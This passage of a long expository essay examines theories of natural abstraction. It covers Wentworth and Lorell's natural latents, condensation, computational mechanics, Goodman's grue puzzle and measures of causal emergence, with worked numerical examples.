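The exact version has a short proof. Given any value of Λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so any possible value of one can occur with any possible value of the other. If $R$ could still have two different values, $X_1$ could sometimes determine one while $X_2$ determined the other. This is impossible because $R$ is a function of each part, so $R$ can have only one value for each value of Λ.

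For the approximate version, split the remaining uncertainty about $R$ into what $X_1$ would remove and what it would leave:

$$H[R\mid\Lambda] = I[R;X_1\mid\Lambda] + H[R\mid\Lambda,X_1]$$

The last term can't exceed $H[R\mid X_1]$, because knowing Λ as well can only reduce uncertainty. As for the other term, $X_1$ can't tell us more about $R$ than it tells us about $R$ and $X_2$ together, so

$$I[R;X_1\mid\Lambda] \le I[X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda] + I[R;X_1\mid\Lambda,X_2]$$

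and the final term here is at most $H[R\mid X_2]$. Putting these together gives

$$H[R\mid\Lambda] \le I[X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda] + H[R\mid X_1] + H[R\mid X_2]$$

If both redundancy errors are at most $\epsilon_{red}$, the right side is at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$, which is Wentworth and Lorell's bound. Small errors in the assumptions therefore lead to small errors in the conclusion, which satisfies the third requirement.

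A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. This makes them the same partition with different labels, which provides the uniqueness needed for the second requirement.

It also follows that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, hers is a function of his, though his may contain other information too. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob is free to use $X_1$ as his latent. $X_1$ counts as a mediator because nothing about it remains uncertain once it is known, and $X_2$ counts for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it has to be a function of each part, which is the redundancy condition.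 In the coin example, Bob's latent is in effect the first flip, and Alice can't recover the identity of her coin from it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these results could also explain why different minds converge on the same concepts. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part from another has a reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with missing inputs has a reason to track whatever is redundant. These are reasonable expectations about learners, but the theorem doesn't prove them.

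### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a new coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which is whether most flips were heads or tails, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

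The uncertainty comes almost entirely from coins that are nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians are likely to disagree only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a probability of 6%. In that range, the median carries up to one bit of uncertainty.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately reduces this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. A direct calculation gives 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight.

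The median is not a natural latent, however. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. The bias accounts for all of it, but neither batch is enough to determine the bias exactly. A compromise is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into sixteen equal intervals and record which one contains the first batch's proportion of heads. This leaves about 0.6 bits of shared information unexplained, and someone who sees only the second batch has about 0.7 bits of uncertainty about which interval was recorded. More flips allow narrower intervals, but the sum of these two errors stays at about 1.3 bits.

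The redundancy error is much smaller for the two-coin bag. With ten flips per batch, the error for the identity of the coin is only 0.003 bits, and it shrinks quickly with more flips. So a quantity with a few well-separated values can be an almost perfect natural latent, while a continuous one always leaves some error. This supports Chan, Lang and Jenner's suggestion that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires abstractions to be roughly discrete. Even when the quantity is continuous, the theorem guarantees that any mediator contains a rough version of it. For example, Bob's variable must nearly determine whether Carol's coin favours heads, even if the exact bias doesn't meet the definition of a natural latent.

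The bag example also shows why it helps to group observations into chunks. One flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, two flips leave 0.26 and ten leave 0.003. Wentworth and Lorell's general error bound also grows with the number of observables, so they would treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two chunks of 500. The drawback is that a latent variable needs to explain only what the chunks share, so the theory doesn't account for any influence between neighbouring rolls in the same chunk.

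### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Redundancy requires a function of $X_1$ that always equals some function of $X_2$, and mediation requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to be independent given that common value.

Suppose a dealer picks a red-backed or a blue-backed deck at random, draws a card, returns it, shuffles and draws again. The colour on the back is an exact natural latent, since either card shows it and the cards are otherwise unrelated. But if one card in a million has a misprinted back, every combination of colours becomes possible, and the only exactly redundant variable is a constant. The deck's colour is still an approximate natural latent, with a redundancy error of about 0.00002 bits. Exact natural latents are therefore too fragile to be of much use outside mathematics.

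Approximate natural latents can also fail to exist. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes two trivial candidates that are always available. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is the mutual information between the parts. A copy of one part satisfies mediation perfectly, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about that part given the other. For two single flips from the bag, the constant has an error of 0.32 bits and the copy has 0.68. The identity of the coin has a total redundancy error of 0.94 bits, which is worse than the error of the constant, even though the constant carries no information.

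Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium. Each large chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the remaining details of distant chunks nearly independent, so the temperature is approximately a natural latent. As with the magnet in the last section, this holds only if the observer doesn't already know the temperature.

They also consider a Markov chain in which one variable changes much more slowly than the rest. An example is a particle bouncing around two chambers joined by a tiny hole. It forgets its position within a chamber after about 100 steps, but has only a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving to the other chamber. After 1,000 steps, it has a 99.9% chance of being in the same chamber, and its earlier position gives almost no other information about where it is now. The chamber is then a natural latent between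 the two times, with a redundancy error of about 0.01 bits. After 10 million steps, the particle has changed chambers about ten times, and the information about its original chamber is gone too. The natural latent therefore exists only over a certain range of times, whereas the Telephone Theorem would imply only that no information survives in the end.

### What the agents must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they can disagree about the rest of the world. Real learners with finite data will agree only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove a lemma that bounds how much a small difference between two probability distributions can affect conditions such as mediation, but their translation theorem has no error term for disagreement.

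Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. For example, a system might store two copies of a random bit $a$ and two unrelated random bits, $b$ and $c$. If the parts are $(a, b)$ and $(a, c)$, then $a$ is an exact natural latent. But if the parts are $(a, a)$ and $(b, c)$, they are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth responds to this kind of worry by arguing that in systems like the gas, many different divisions into well-separated chunks give nearly the same result. That is true of the gas, but a theory of abstraction would have to include a way to tell which systems are like it.

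Finally, Bob's latent has to explain the whole connection between the parts. Even then, the theorem proves only that a translation exists, and a function can exist but be practically impossible to compute, as Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out about Wentworth's earlier work. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### The nanomachine objection

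A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth publishes most of his work, argued that the state of a system can be a good abstraction even if you can't infer it from any one part. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, though you may be able to tell from a large piece of the dog. In a nanomachine where every atom has a precise place, even a large piece might not be enough. An arm in one position might be consistent with the machine extracting resources or travelling quickly, and you would need to see the whole arrangement to know which.

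An extreme version has three parts, each set to 0 or 1. The machine travels if the number of 1s is odd and extracts resources if it is even. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the parts are independent, and knowing any two of them gives no information about which mode the machine is in. A constant is then a perfect natural latent, so the theory leaves out the machine's mode, which is the first thing an engineer would want to know.

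Wentworth accepted the problem and called it an active topic of research. He thought that requiring every part to reveal the latent was too strong for most everyday abstractions. He had also used a weaker condition, that one can recover the latent after losing any single part, but this is too weak when the parts are atoms, since one can still recognise a dog after losing many of them. He suggested something in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms. The obvious way to formalise this fails, because one can encode a message so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it but no single piece gives any information about it. Each piece of such a code must hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the pieces might solve the problem.

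The objector considered two fixes. The first is to compare the whole system at different times. A machine that stays in travel mode for an hour is in that mode in every complete snapshot, so the mode is redundant across snapshots even though it isn't redundant across components. This works for the three-part machine, but only once someone has decided to treat moments, rather than components, as the parts. The second is to build abstractions in layers, with molecules defined over atoms and larger structures over molecules. The objector admitted that this didn't quite work yet.

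### Translatable but useless

A natural latent can also be not worth having. In another of Wentworth's examples, Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies only the green ones and adds his own purple lines. The green lines are an exact natural latent between the two pictures. A reader objected that these lines are completely arbitrary, and so a poor model for concepts such as heat.

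Another reader replied that only the pictures are arbitrary, not the latent. If many artists copied the same lines, and business owners liked to hang the pictures on their walls, a visitor could learn something about the owner of a house from the lines. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it implies that a variable's usefulness depends on how it relates to things outside the two parts. There are also far too many natural latents for an agent to learn them all. Dogs have one, and so may grey dogs, three-legged dogs and every other group of dogs with something in common. The theorem shows that agents can translate any of these, but it doesn't determine which ones are worth learning.

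### Latents that the data do not pin down

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser kind of redundancy. A stochastic natural latent doesn't have to be readable from either part. The requirement is only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other:

$$I[\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1] \approx 0 \qquad I[\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2] \approx 0$$

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in August 2025, gives the example of a cold bathroom, where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, once you've seen the mirror you learn nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The corresponding deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is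 above or below that threshold.

Probabilistic models often use stochastic latents, which are not unique because adding random noise to one gives another. Wentworth and Lorell said that stochastic latents had forced an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in an earlier version of the paper. They hoped to prove that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and announced their own proof in August, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. Gillen and Harwood then searched numerically for the best latents of each kind. In the cases they tried, the best deterministic latent never seemed to have more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

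A year after the failed proof, Lorell (2026) published a new one in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most $C$ times that of any stochastic latent, where $C$ is 1,771 for every probability distribution with finitely many values. Lorell produced the proof over about a month with the help of large language models. He chose not to write it out in prose, but Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts it. A reader who had independently formalised the same conjecture confirmed that the proof covers that version too. Lorell and his readers soon reduced $C$ to 698 and then to 96. One reader also reported that $C$ can't be below 1.948, and extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

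The proof settles the question in principle, but $C = 96$ is still too large to be much use. In Carol's example, each batch gives half a bit of information about the bias to someone who has already seen the other batch, so the bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits, and the sixteen intervals have an error of about 1.3 bits. The guarantee would be useful if $C$ were near 2.

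A reader wanted to strengthen the theorem by requiring the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and comparing only their redundancy errors. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin flip and $X_2$ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent equals $X_1$ a random 1% of the time and is otherwise blank, so its redundancy error is only 0.005 bits. A constant latent has slightly too much mediation error to qualify, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times more. Making the stochastic latent blank more often increases this ratio without limit. Lorell's version avoids the problem because it adds all the errors together, and by that measure the constant is almost as good.

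### Condensation

Natural latents put everything that several parts share into one variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead divides shared information among several latent variables, according to which parts share it. Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

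Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara keep diaries. All three record whether today is a holiday. Anna and Ben live in the same town and also record whether there was a storm. Each diary contains one private fact as well. If all these facts are independent and worth one bit each, the retrieval costs in bits are as follows:

| Diaries that a visitor asks about | One notebook for everything | One notebook per diary | Separate notebooks for shared facts |
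|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Clara's | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Anna's and Ben's | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The last column has the lowest possible value in every row. The three diaries have no natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because the holiday alone doesn't explain why Anna's and Ben's diaries agree about the storm, and a variable that includes the storm can't be determined from Clara's diary. Condensation keeps the holiday and the storm as two separate latents.

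In general, let $Y_B$ be the notebook whose tags are the set $B$. When a visitor asks about a set $A$, the cost is

$$\text{score}(A) = \sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset} H[\,Y_B \mid Y_{\text{above }B}\,] \;\ge\; H[X_A]$$

The notebooks above $B$ have all of its tags and at least one more. A clerk who fetches $Y_B$ always fetches those too, so $Y_B$ can leave out anything they contain. A condensation is perfect if its score equals the lower bound for every set $A$. Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data agree: each latent, together with everything above it, determines its counterpart in the other. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), he also has a version for imperfect condensations, which may require looking at a slightly wider group of latents to recover information that has leaked between neighbouring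 concepts. Eisenstat calls the result the objectivity theorem in *Research directions in condensation* (2026).

Gillen and Chiang prove that Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result is a special case. Any natural latent gives a condensation, with at most twice the original error, in which the latent has every tag and each part has a private notebook. Conversely, collecting the shared latents of any condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered after losing any one part. For example, the holiday and the storm together form a latent of this weaker kind, because any two of the diaries reveal both. Getting the stronger kind requires that almost nothing be shared by only some of the parts.

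Condensation doesn't solve the nanomachine problem. Suppose visitors can ask about each of the machine's three parts and about its mode. Any three of these four variables are independent, so no two share information that a common notebook could hold. Any three also determine the fourth, so the four variables together have only three bits of entropy, but four private notebooks contain four bits. Therefore, no perfect condensation exists. Demski notes that cases of this type can rule out even approximately perfect ones.

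He also criticises the information desk model for leaving out how much computation the clerk has to do and for depending on visitors asking several questions at once. If each visitor asked one question and storage carried no penalty, the best library would have a separate notebook for every question and no shared concepts. Demski suggests penalising storage as well as retrieval, which would favour shared notebooks again, but nobody has yet worked out such a theory.

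Demski says Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that condensation, as it stands, also has a correct set of latents when the conditions hold. These latents are correct relative to the starting variables, which Demski prefers to think of as questions of interest to the person asking. For example, if visitors stopped asking about Anna's diary, the storm would become one of Ben's private facts.

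## Does what matters depend on the question asked?

The best abstraction might always depend on which questions people ask. Any partition of the microstates, however strange, is the best abstraction for the question of which of its blocks the system is in, because it keeps exactly the information needed to answer and no coarser partition would be enough. Even a small system has an enormous number of these partitions. If nothing in the system favours one question over another, then nothing in it favours one abstraction over another, and anyone who calls a variable "natural" has an unstated question in mind.

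Once someone has chosen the question, the right partition follows mathematically, so this objection doesn't make abstractions a matter of taste. But if the objection is correct, no theory can meet the first requirement, which is to select the variables without anyone specifying what matters.

### How a question fixes a partition

Palessandro gives an example with a row of bits numbered from 0. Bit 0 is a display, and the other bits are hidden and never change. At each step, the display copies one of the hidden bits, according to a fixed schedule. Suppose it will copy bit 2, then bit 5, then bit 2 again. Someone who has to say what the display shows now and over those three steps needs bits 0, 2 and 5, and can merge all microstates that agree on those three. If they only have to say what it shows now and at the next step, they need only bits 0 and 2. Someone who wants to know the value of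 bit 7 needs only that bit.

The horizon matters just as much in real systems. In the cubic centimetre of argon from the first section, the present energy is an excellent predictor of the energy a millisecond later. But Shalizi and Moore point out that if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that each reading is useless for predicting the next. The best partition for that task is the trivial one with a single block. Similarly, they explain that physicists keep both local densities and bulk averages for a fluid because the two are useful for answering different questions.

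### Grouping pasts by the futures they predict

Observers seldom know a system's microstate. What they usually have is a record of past observations. Computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and colleagues have developed since 1989, is a way to coarse-grain such records. It puts two pasts into the same group, called a causal state, exactly when they give the same probabilities for the whole future:

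$$\text{past} \sim \text{past}' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}) = P(\text{future}\mid\text{past}')$$

Suppose a lamp flashes green, green, red, over and over. To predict only the next flash, an observer needs to sort pasts into two groups, those followed by green and those followed by red. Predicting the next two flashes takes three groups, because a red flash is followed by two greens, while the first green is followed by another green and then a red. Longer horizons require no more groups, so the lamp has three causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe this refinement for the general case in *Computational Mechanics*. They start with the groups needed to predict one observation, subdivide them to predict two, three and so on, and obtain the causal states in the limit.

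The causal states are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive power, and they are unique apart from differences that have zero probability. Their entropy, called the statistical complexity, is the amount of information about the past that an optimal predictor has to store. For the lamp, this is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Despite their name, causal states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different circumstances only if the observer sees the whole system, according to *Causal blankets* (2020). Otherwise they are just the best available predictors.

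All of this depends on what the observer records. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies causal states to one-dimensional spin models. For the Ising chain with $K = 1$, someone who reads the spins from left to right needs to remember only the latest spin to predict the rest, so there are two causal states and the statistical complexity is 1 bit. If the observer instead records only whether each spin matches the one before it, and there is no magnetic field, the records are independent of each other. Remembering past records doesn't help predict the next one, so there is only one causal state and the statistical complexity is zero.

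Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence but argue that, once the question is chosen, the system's dynamics objectively determine whether an observer should add variables or merge values. If past measurements improve predictions made from present ones, the variables are incomplete. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields applied to it before, but an observer who also measures its present magnetisation no longer needs that history. If two values always predict the same future, the observer should merge them. In some liquid crystals, for instance, the rod-shaped molecules are symmetric end to end, so a physicist recording which way they point can treat opposite directions as the same. Shalizi and Moore call the result "objective explanations of subjective quantities".

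This is a good account of how physicists improve their variables. Two observers who start with the same measurements will end up with the same partition, which satisfies the uniqueness requirement, but they still have to supply the measurements. The definition is also exact, so two pasts belong to different causal states if one gives rain tomorrow a 50% chance and the other gives it 50.1%. Algorithms can find the causal states given enough data, but a learner with limited memory would do better to merge nearly equivalent pasts, which requires deciding which errors are acceptable.

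### Four microstates and one bit of memory

The dependence on questions is a much bigger problem when memory is limited. Suppose an agent can store only one bit about the two-bit system from the first section, which has four equally likely microstates. The table shows how many bits of information each stored variable gives about each of the three yes-or-no questions that divide the microstates evenly.

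| Stored variable | First bit | Second bit | Whether they differ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Whether both are 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

Each of the balanced variables answers one question completely and gives no information about the others, so all three have the same average. The last row, which singles out 00, gives a little information about every question. Singling out any other microstate gives the same result. These four variables and the three balanced ones are the only ways to divide four microstates into two blocks.

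The balanced variables are tied unless some questions matter more than others. If the agent has to report the first bit half the time and each of the other two variables a quarter of the time, storing the first bit scores 0.5 and storing either of the others scores 0.25. These weights come from the agent's task and not from the system, whose four microstates are still equally likely.

The scoring rule also matters. Suppose the agent has to guess each answer and only correct guesses count. If it stores a balanced variable, it is always right about one question and right half the time about the other two, which averages 67%. If it stores whether both bits are 0, it is right 75% of the time on every question. The compromise now scores higher, although the microstates, memory and weights are unchanged.

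A bigger system doesn't help. For ten bits, there are 1,023 questions of the form "is the number of 1s among these positions odd?", one for each non-empty set of positions. An agent with room for five bits can store the answers to five independent questions. By combining them, it can answer 31 in total, or 3%, but it has no information about any single one of the rest. If every question counts equally, it makes no difference which five independent answers the agent stores.

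### Grue emeralds and ugly ducklings

A puzzle devised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why we can't break the tie by calling the first and second bits simple properties and "whether they differ" a compound. In Quine's (1969) version, an emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before tomorrow and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before tomorrow and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. These observations fit both the prediction that the first emerald examined tomorrow will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

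The emerald example has the same structure as the two-bit system. Let the first bit be 0 for stones examined by today and 1 for the rest, and let the second be 0 for green and 1 for blue. Then a stone is grue if its two bits match. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would define a green stone as one that was examined by today and is grue, or is examined later and is bleen. For that person "green" is the compound term, so which variable looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

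Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that one can safely extend them from past cases to new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates from others. Goodman distinguished them by entrenchment, since people have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue". Entrenchment depends on human habits, so a learner that doesn't share those habits can't use it.

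A better reason to prefer "green" to "grue" is that a spectrometer can detect green without a clock, while an instrument that detected grue would need one. This reason appeals to physics rather than habit, since light interacts with emeralds the same way today and tomorrow. But it assumes we already know which instruments are simple and which laws stay the same, and we learned that by induction too. Titelbaum argues in *Not Enough There There* that dividing properties into natural and non-natural ones doesn't remove the difficulty, because the evidence by itself contains too little information to favour one conclusion over another.

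Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is a similar result about likeness. If every set of microstates counts as a property, then counting shared properties can't tell us which microstates are most alike, and so which to merge. Four microstates have 15 non-empty sets. For any two of the microstates, four of these sets contain both, eight contain only one, and three contain neither. In general, any two of $n$ things share $2^{n-2}$ properties. By this count, a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as it resembles another duckling. Counting the partitions that group two microstates together doesn't help either, since exactly 5 of the 15 partitions of four microstates put any given pair in the same block. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both the duckling and grue.

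Ducklings obviously resemble one another more than they resemble swans, so some part of the argument must be wrong. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson considers restricting what counts as a property. The philosopher David Armstrong, for example, accepted properties joined by "and" but not those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that on Armstrong's view each thing has at most one property, so two different things have nothing in common, which is just as absurd. Blumson instead keeps all the properties but gives more weight to the more natural or important ones.

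*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) defines the weights precisely, giving a property more weight if a shorter computer program can generate the set of things that have it. This separates ducklings from swans, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. If the two bits are built-in variables, the program for "whether they differ" is longer than the one for the second bit. If the built-in variables are instead the first bit and the difference, the program for the second bit is longer. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language matters less for very complicated properties. For four microstates, that fixed amount can easily be larger than the difference between the programs.

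### Locality narrows the questions

The uniform tie treats every question as equally worth asking, but physics makes many questions about a system's surroundings equivalent to simpler ones. In the Ising chain, a block of ten spins has 1,024 microstates. Spins interact only with their neighbours, so nothing outside the block depends on its eight inner spins once the two end spins are known. Anyone who asks only about the outside can therefore merge the 1,024 microstates into the same four groups, even if they share none of our interests. This is the best argument that natural abstractions don't just reflect our questions.

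The saving is smaller in higher dimensions. On a square grid, a 10×10 block has 100 spins, 36 of them on its edge. Locality therefore reduces 2^100 microstates to 2^36 groups, which is still about 69 billion. Reducing these to a single number like the magnetisation requires noise to erase most of the information in the edge spins, and a decision about how far from the block the questions should be. Koch-Janusz and Ringel make that decision when they set the width of the buffer.

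The reply also fails for anyone who wants to know about the inside of the block. A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetised regions. A compass a metre away responds, if at all, only to their combined field, but the disk's owner cares about each region separately. Wentworth could answer that the data is available at a distance, because a read head can detect each region and a computer can send the result anywhere. That is true, but then whether one region's direction counts as an abstraction depends on whether somebody has plugged in the disk. People build such devices to carry the details they care about over long distances.

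Locality therefore makes what matters depend much less on the question, as long as the question is about distant things. We then choose a distance and a set of variables in which the interactions are local, rather than a specific question. This is progress because one distance can replace many questions.

### Some questions share a summary

Another reply is that many different questions can be answered with the same abstraction. Someone who knows the temperature and density of a gas can work out its pressure, the speed of sound in it, and whether it will melt an ice cube. If enough useful questions share an abstraction in this way, it hardly matters which of them an agent starts with.

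Whether this works depends on the family of questions. To answer several questions, an agent needs every distinction that any of them requires. These distinctions overlap almost completely for the questions about the gas, but not at all for the three balanced questions about the two-bit system. Answering any two of those three requires keeping all four microstates, so the agent can also answer the third but has discarded nothing. Even for the gas, adding a question about where one particular molecule is would make the shared summary much more detailed.

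Natural latents are the most careful version of this reply, because a natural latent is useful for every question about one part of the world that someone might try to answer using another part. But what matters then depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are the two bits, the only natural latent is a constant, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't help an agent with one bit of memory choose what to store.

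### Real agents don't face every question equally often

No animal or AI model needs to answer all 1,023 questions about ten bits equally often. A bird has to find food and avoid cats, and it has no use for most partitions of its visual field. Its questions have very unequal weights, so the tie doesn't arise in practice. These unequal weights explain why learners can choose between abstractions, and researchers can measure them, for instance by counting how often a prediction affects what an animal eats. But the weights describe the bird and its circumstances, so what matters still depends on the questions asked. Two learners will share abstractions to the extent that their weights are similar, or that locality and shared summaries make the differences unimportant.

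Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, tries to derive the coarse-graining from an agent's physical limits instead. An agent that takes in detailed images will almost never see exactly the same one twice, so it can't learn from repetition unless it groups them. It also has limited energy, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. Li concludes that meaning must take a discrete, symbolic form that fits within this limit.

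The argument about repetition explains why agents must group their observations, but many groupings would make observations repeat often enough. The energy limit is too loose to determine which one to use. At room temperature, a brain that uses 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. That is ten times the information in the complete microstate of the cubic centimetre of argon, so Landauer's principle alone wouldn't stop a brain from tracking every atom. Li's own definition puts two observations in the same group if they are indistinguishable for the purpose of the agent's goal, so the grouping still depends on the goal, which sets the agent's rewards and guides its actions.

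### Letting a criterion choose

Instead of choosing a question, one could also choose a general measure of how good a description is and look for the coarse-graining that maximises it. Rizi grants that the right level of description depends on the question, since an economist studying a financial crisis has no use for atoms. But he thinks large-scale behaviour can still have objective, measurable signatures, such as causal strength.

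Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a measure of this type, called effective information. To find it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and calculates the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one. Hoel and colleagues call it causal emergence when a coarse description has more effective information than the fine one.

For example, suppose a system has states A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to one of those three at random, and from D it always stays at D. If an experimenter sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so it has 2 bits of entropy. The random moves among A, B and C account for 1.19 of those bits, which leaves 0.81 bits of effective information. If A, B and C are merged into one block, each of the two coarse states always leads to itself. Setting those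 two states equally often gives 1 bit of effective information, which is more than the original description gives.

The extra 0.19 bits comes entirely from a change in weights. The experimenter chose D a quarter of the time in the fine description but half the time in the coarse one. If they had kept choosing it a quarter of the time, the coarse description would also have 0.81 bits. Choosing each coarse value equally often is neutral between blocks but not between microstates. Hoel could defend this choice on the grounds that someone who controls only the coarse variable has no reason to favour one value, but it is still a choice of weights, as is giving every question equal weight.

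The partition itself is sensible, and Shalizi and Moore's preferred measure selects it without changing any weights. They divide the information a variable provides about the future by its entropy, and call a coarse variable emergent if its ratio is higher than the fine variable's. In the same example, the ratio is 0.81 to 2, or 41%, for the full state and 100% for the coarse variable. For the argon, they get 87% for the energy and 50% for the microstate, although the energy figure uses a time step of a millisecond and the microstate figure uses a nanosecond.

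These measures don't always agree. Suppose the two-bit system never changes. Then every variable that keeps any information predicts its own future perfectly, and has a ratio of 100%, but effective information is highest for the microstate, at 2 bits. If the agent is limited to two blocks, all seven possible partitions have a ratio of 100% and 1 bit of effective information, so the agent can't use either measure to choose which bit to store.

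In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) examine what such measures have in common. They use category theory, in which a description consists of objects, such as states, and arrows between them, such as transitions. A coarse-graining translates one description into another while preserving how arrows combine in sequence. Liu and Zhang call a coarse-graining emergent if it belongs to a class the user allows, does more than rename things, and improves an attribute the user has chosen.

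They find that the amount of detail discarded doesn't determine the result. In one test, they reduced two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each. Three measures of connectivity all rose for the network of loosely linked groups and all fell for the one whose groups formed a ring. They also reduced polygons from 81 corners to nine. In one case, two measures of symmetry both improved. In another, one improved and the other got worse, so people who cared about different measures could reach opposite verdicts.

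Liu and Zhang conclude that maximising an attribute only partly reduces how much the choice of coarse-graining depends on the observer. Two people who agree on the attribute and on which coarse-grainings to allow no longer have to agree on a point of view. If they change either, a different coarse-graining may be best. The best one might also be tied with others, or be worse than the original description. Liu and Zhang say that category theory can't determine which attributes matter, and leave that to each scientific community.

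One criticism of the original method for maximising effective information is that it ignored whether the coarse description was faithful to the system. A description is faithful if coarse-graining a state and then applying the coarse rule gives the same result as letting the system evolve and then coarse-graining. Later versions also require the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a specified accuracy. This rules out some misleading partitions, but someone still has to choose the accuracy.

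### Variables that nobody can list in advance

Palessandro proves that in some infinite systems it is impossible to list in advance every variable one will ever need, even after choosing an observable, a horizon and a criterion. The motivation comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argues that evolution keeps making new features of organisms relevant in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand.

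The proof uses the row of bits with a display, but makes the row infinite. In the first version, the display copies bits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. The variables needed to predict it keep changing, but the order is known in advance, so we can tell when each bit will matter. In the second version, the schedule is set by running every possible computer program, alternating among them so that each gets as many steps as it needs. When program $n$ halts, the display copies bit $n$, so bit $n$ matters at some point if and only if program $n$ eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every bit whether it will ever matter.

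If a bit is going to matter, anyone who waits long enough will find out, but there is no general way to establish that a bit will never matter and is safe to forget.

Nothing like this can happen in a finite system with fixed, known rules. Its schedule must eventually repeat, and by then an observer will have seen every variable it uses. But Palessandro notes that the list of variables can still be impossible to complete in practice. A schedule controlled by 300 bits could take up to 2^300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90, to repeat.

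The infinite example is contrived, because Palessandro built its schedule to run programs, and nobody has shown that a gas or a neural network behaves this way. An agent with a deadline also avoids the problem, because it can compute the variables it needs by running the schedule up to that deadline. The result does count against a permanent list of variables worth keeping, at least for a world that is unbounded and complicated enough to run any program. In such a world, even an agent that knew exactly which question it had to answer might have to keep adding variables.

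## What should an agent with goals keep track of?

An agent can forget anything that would never change what it chooses to do. But it may need to remember a detail that most large-scale descriptions leave out.

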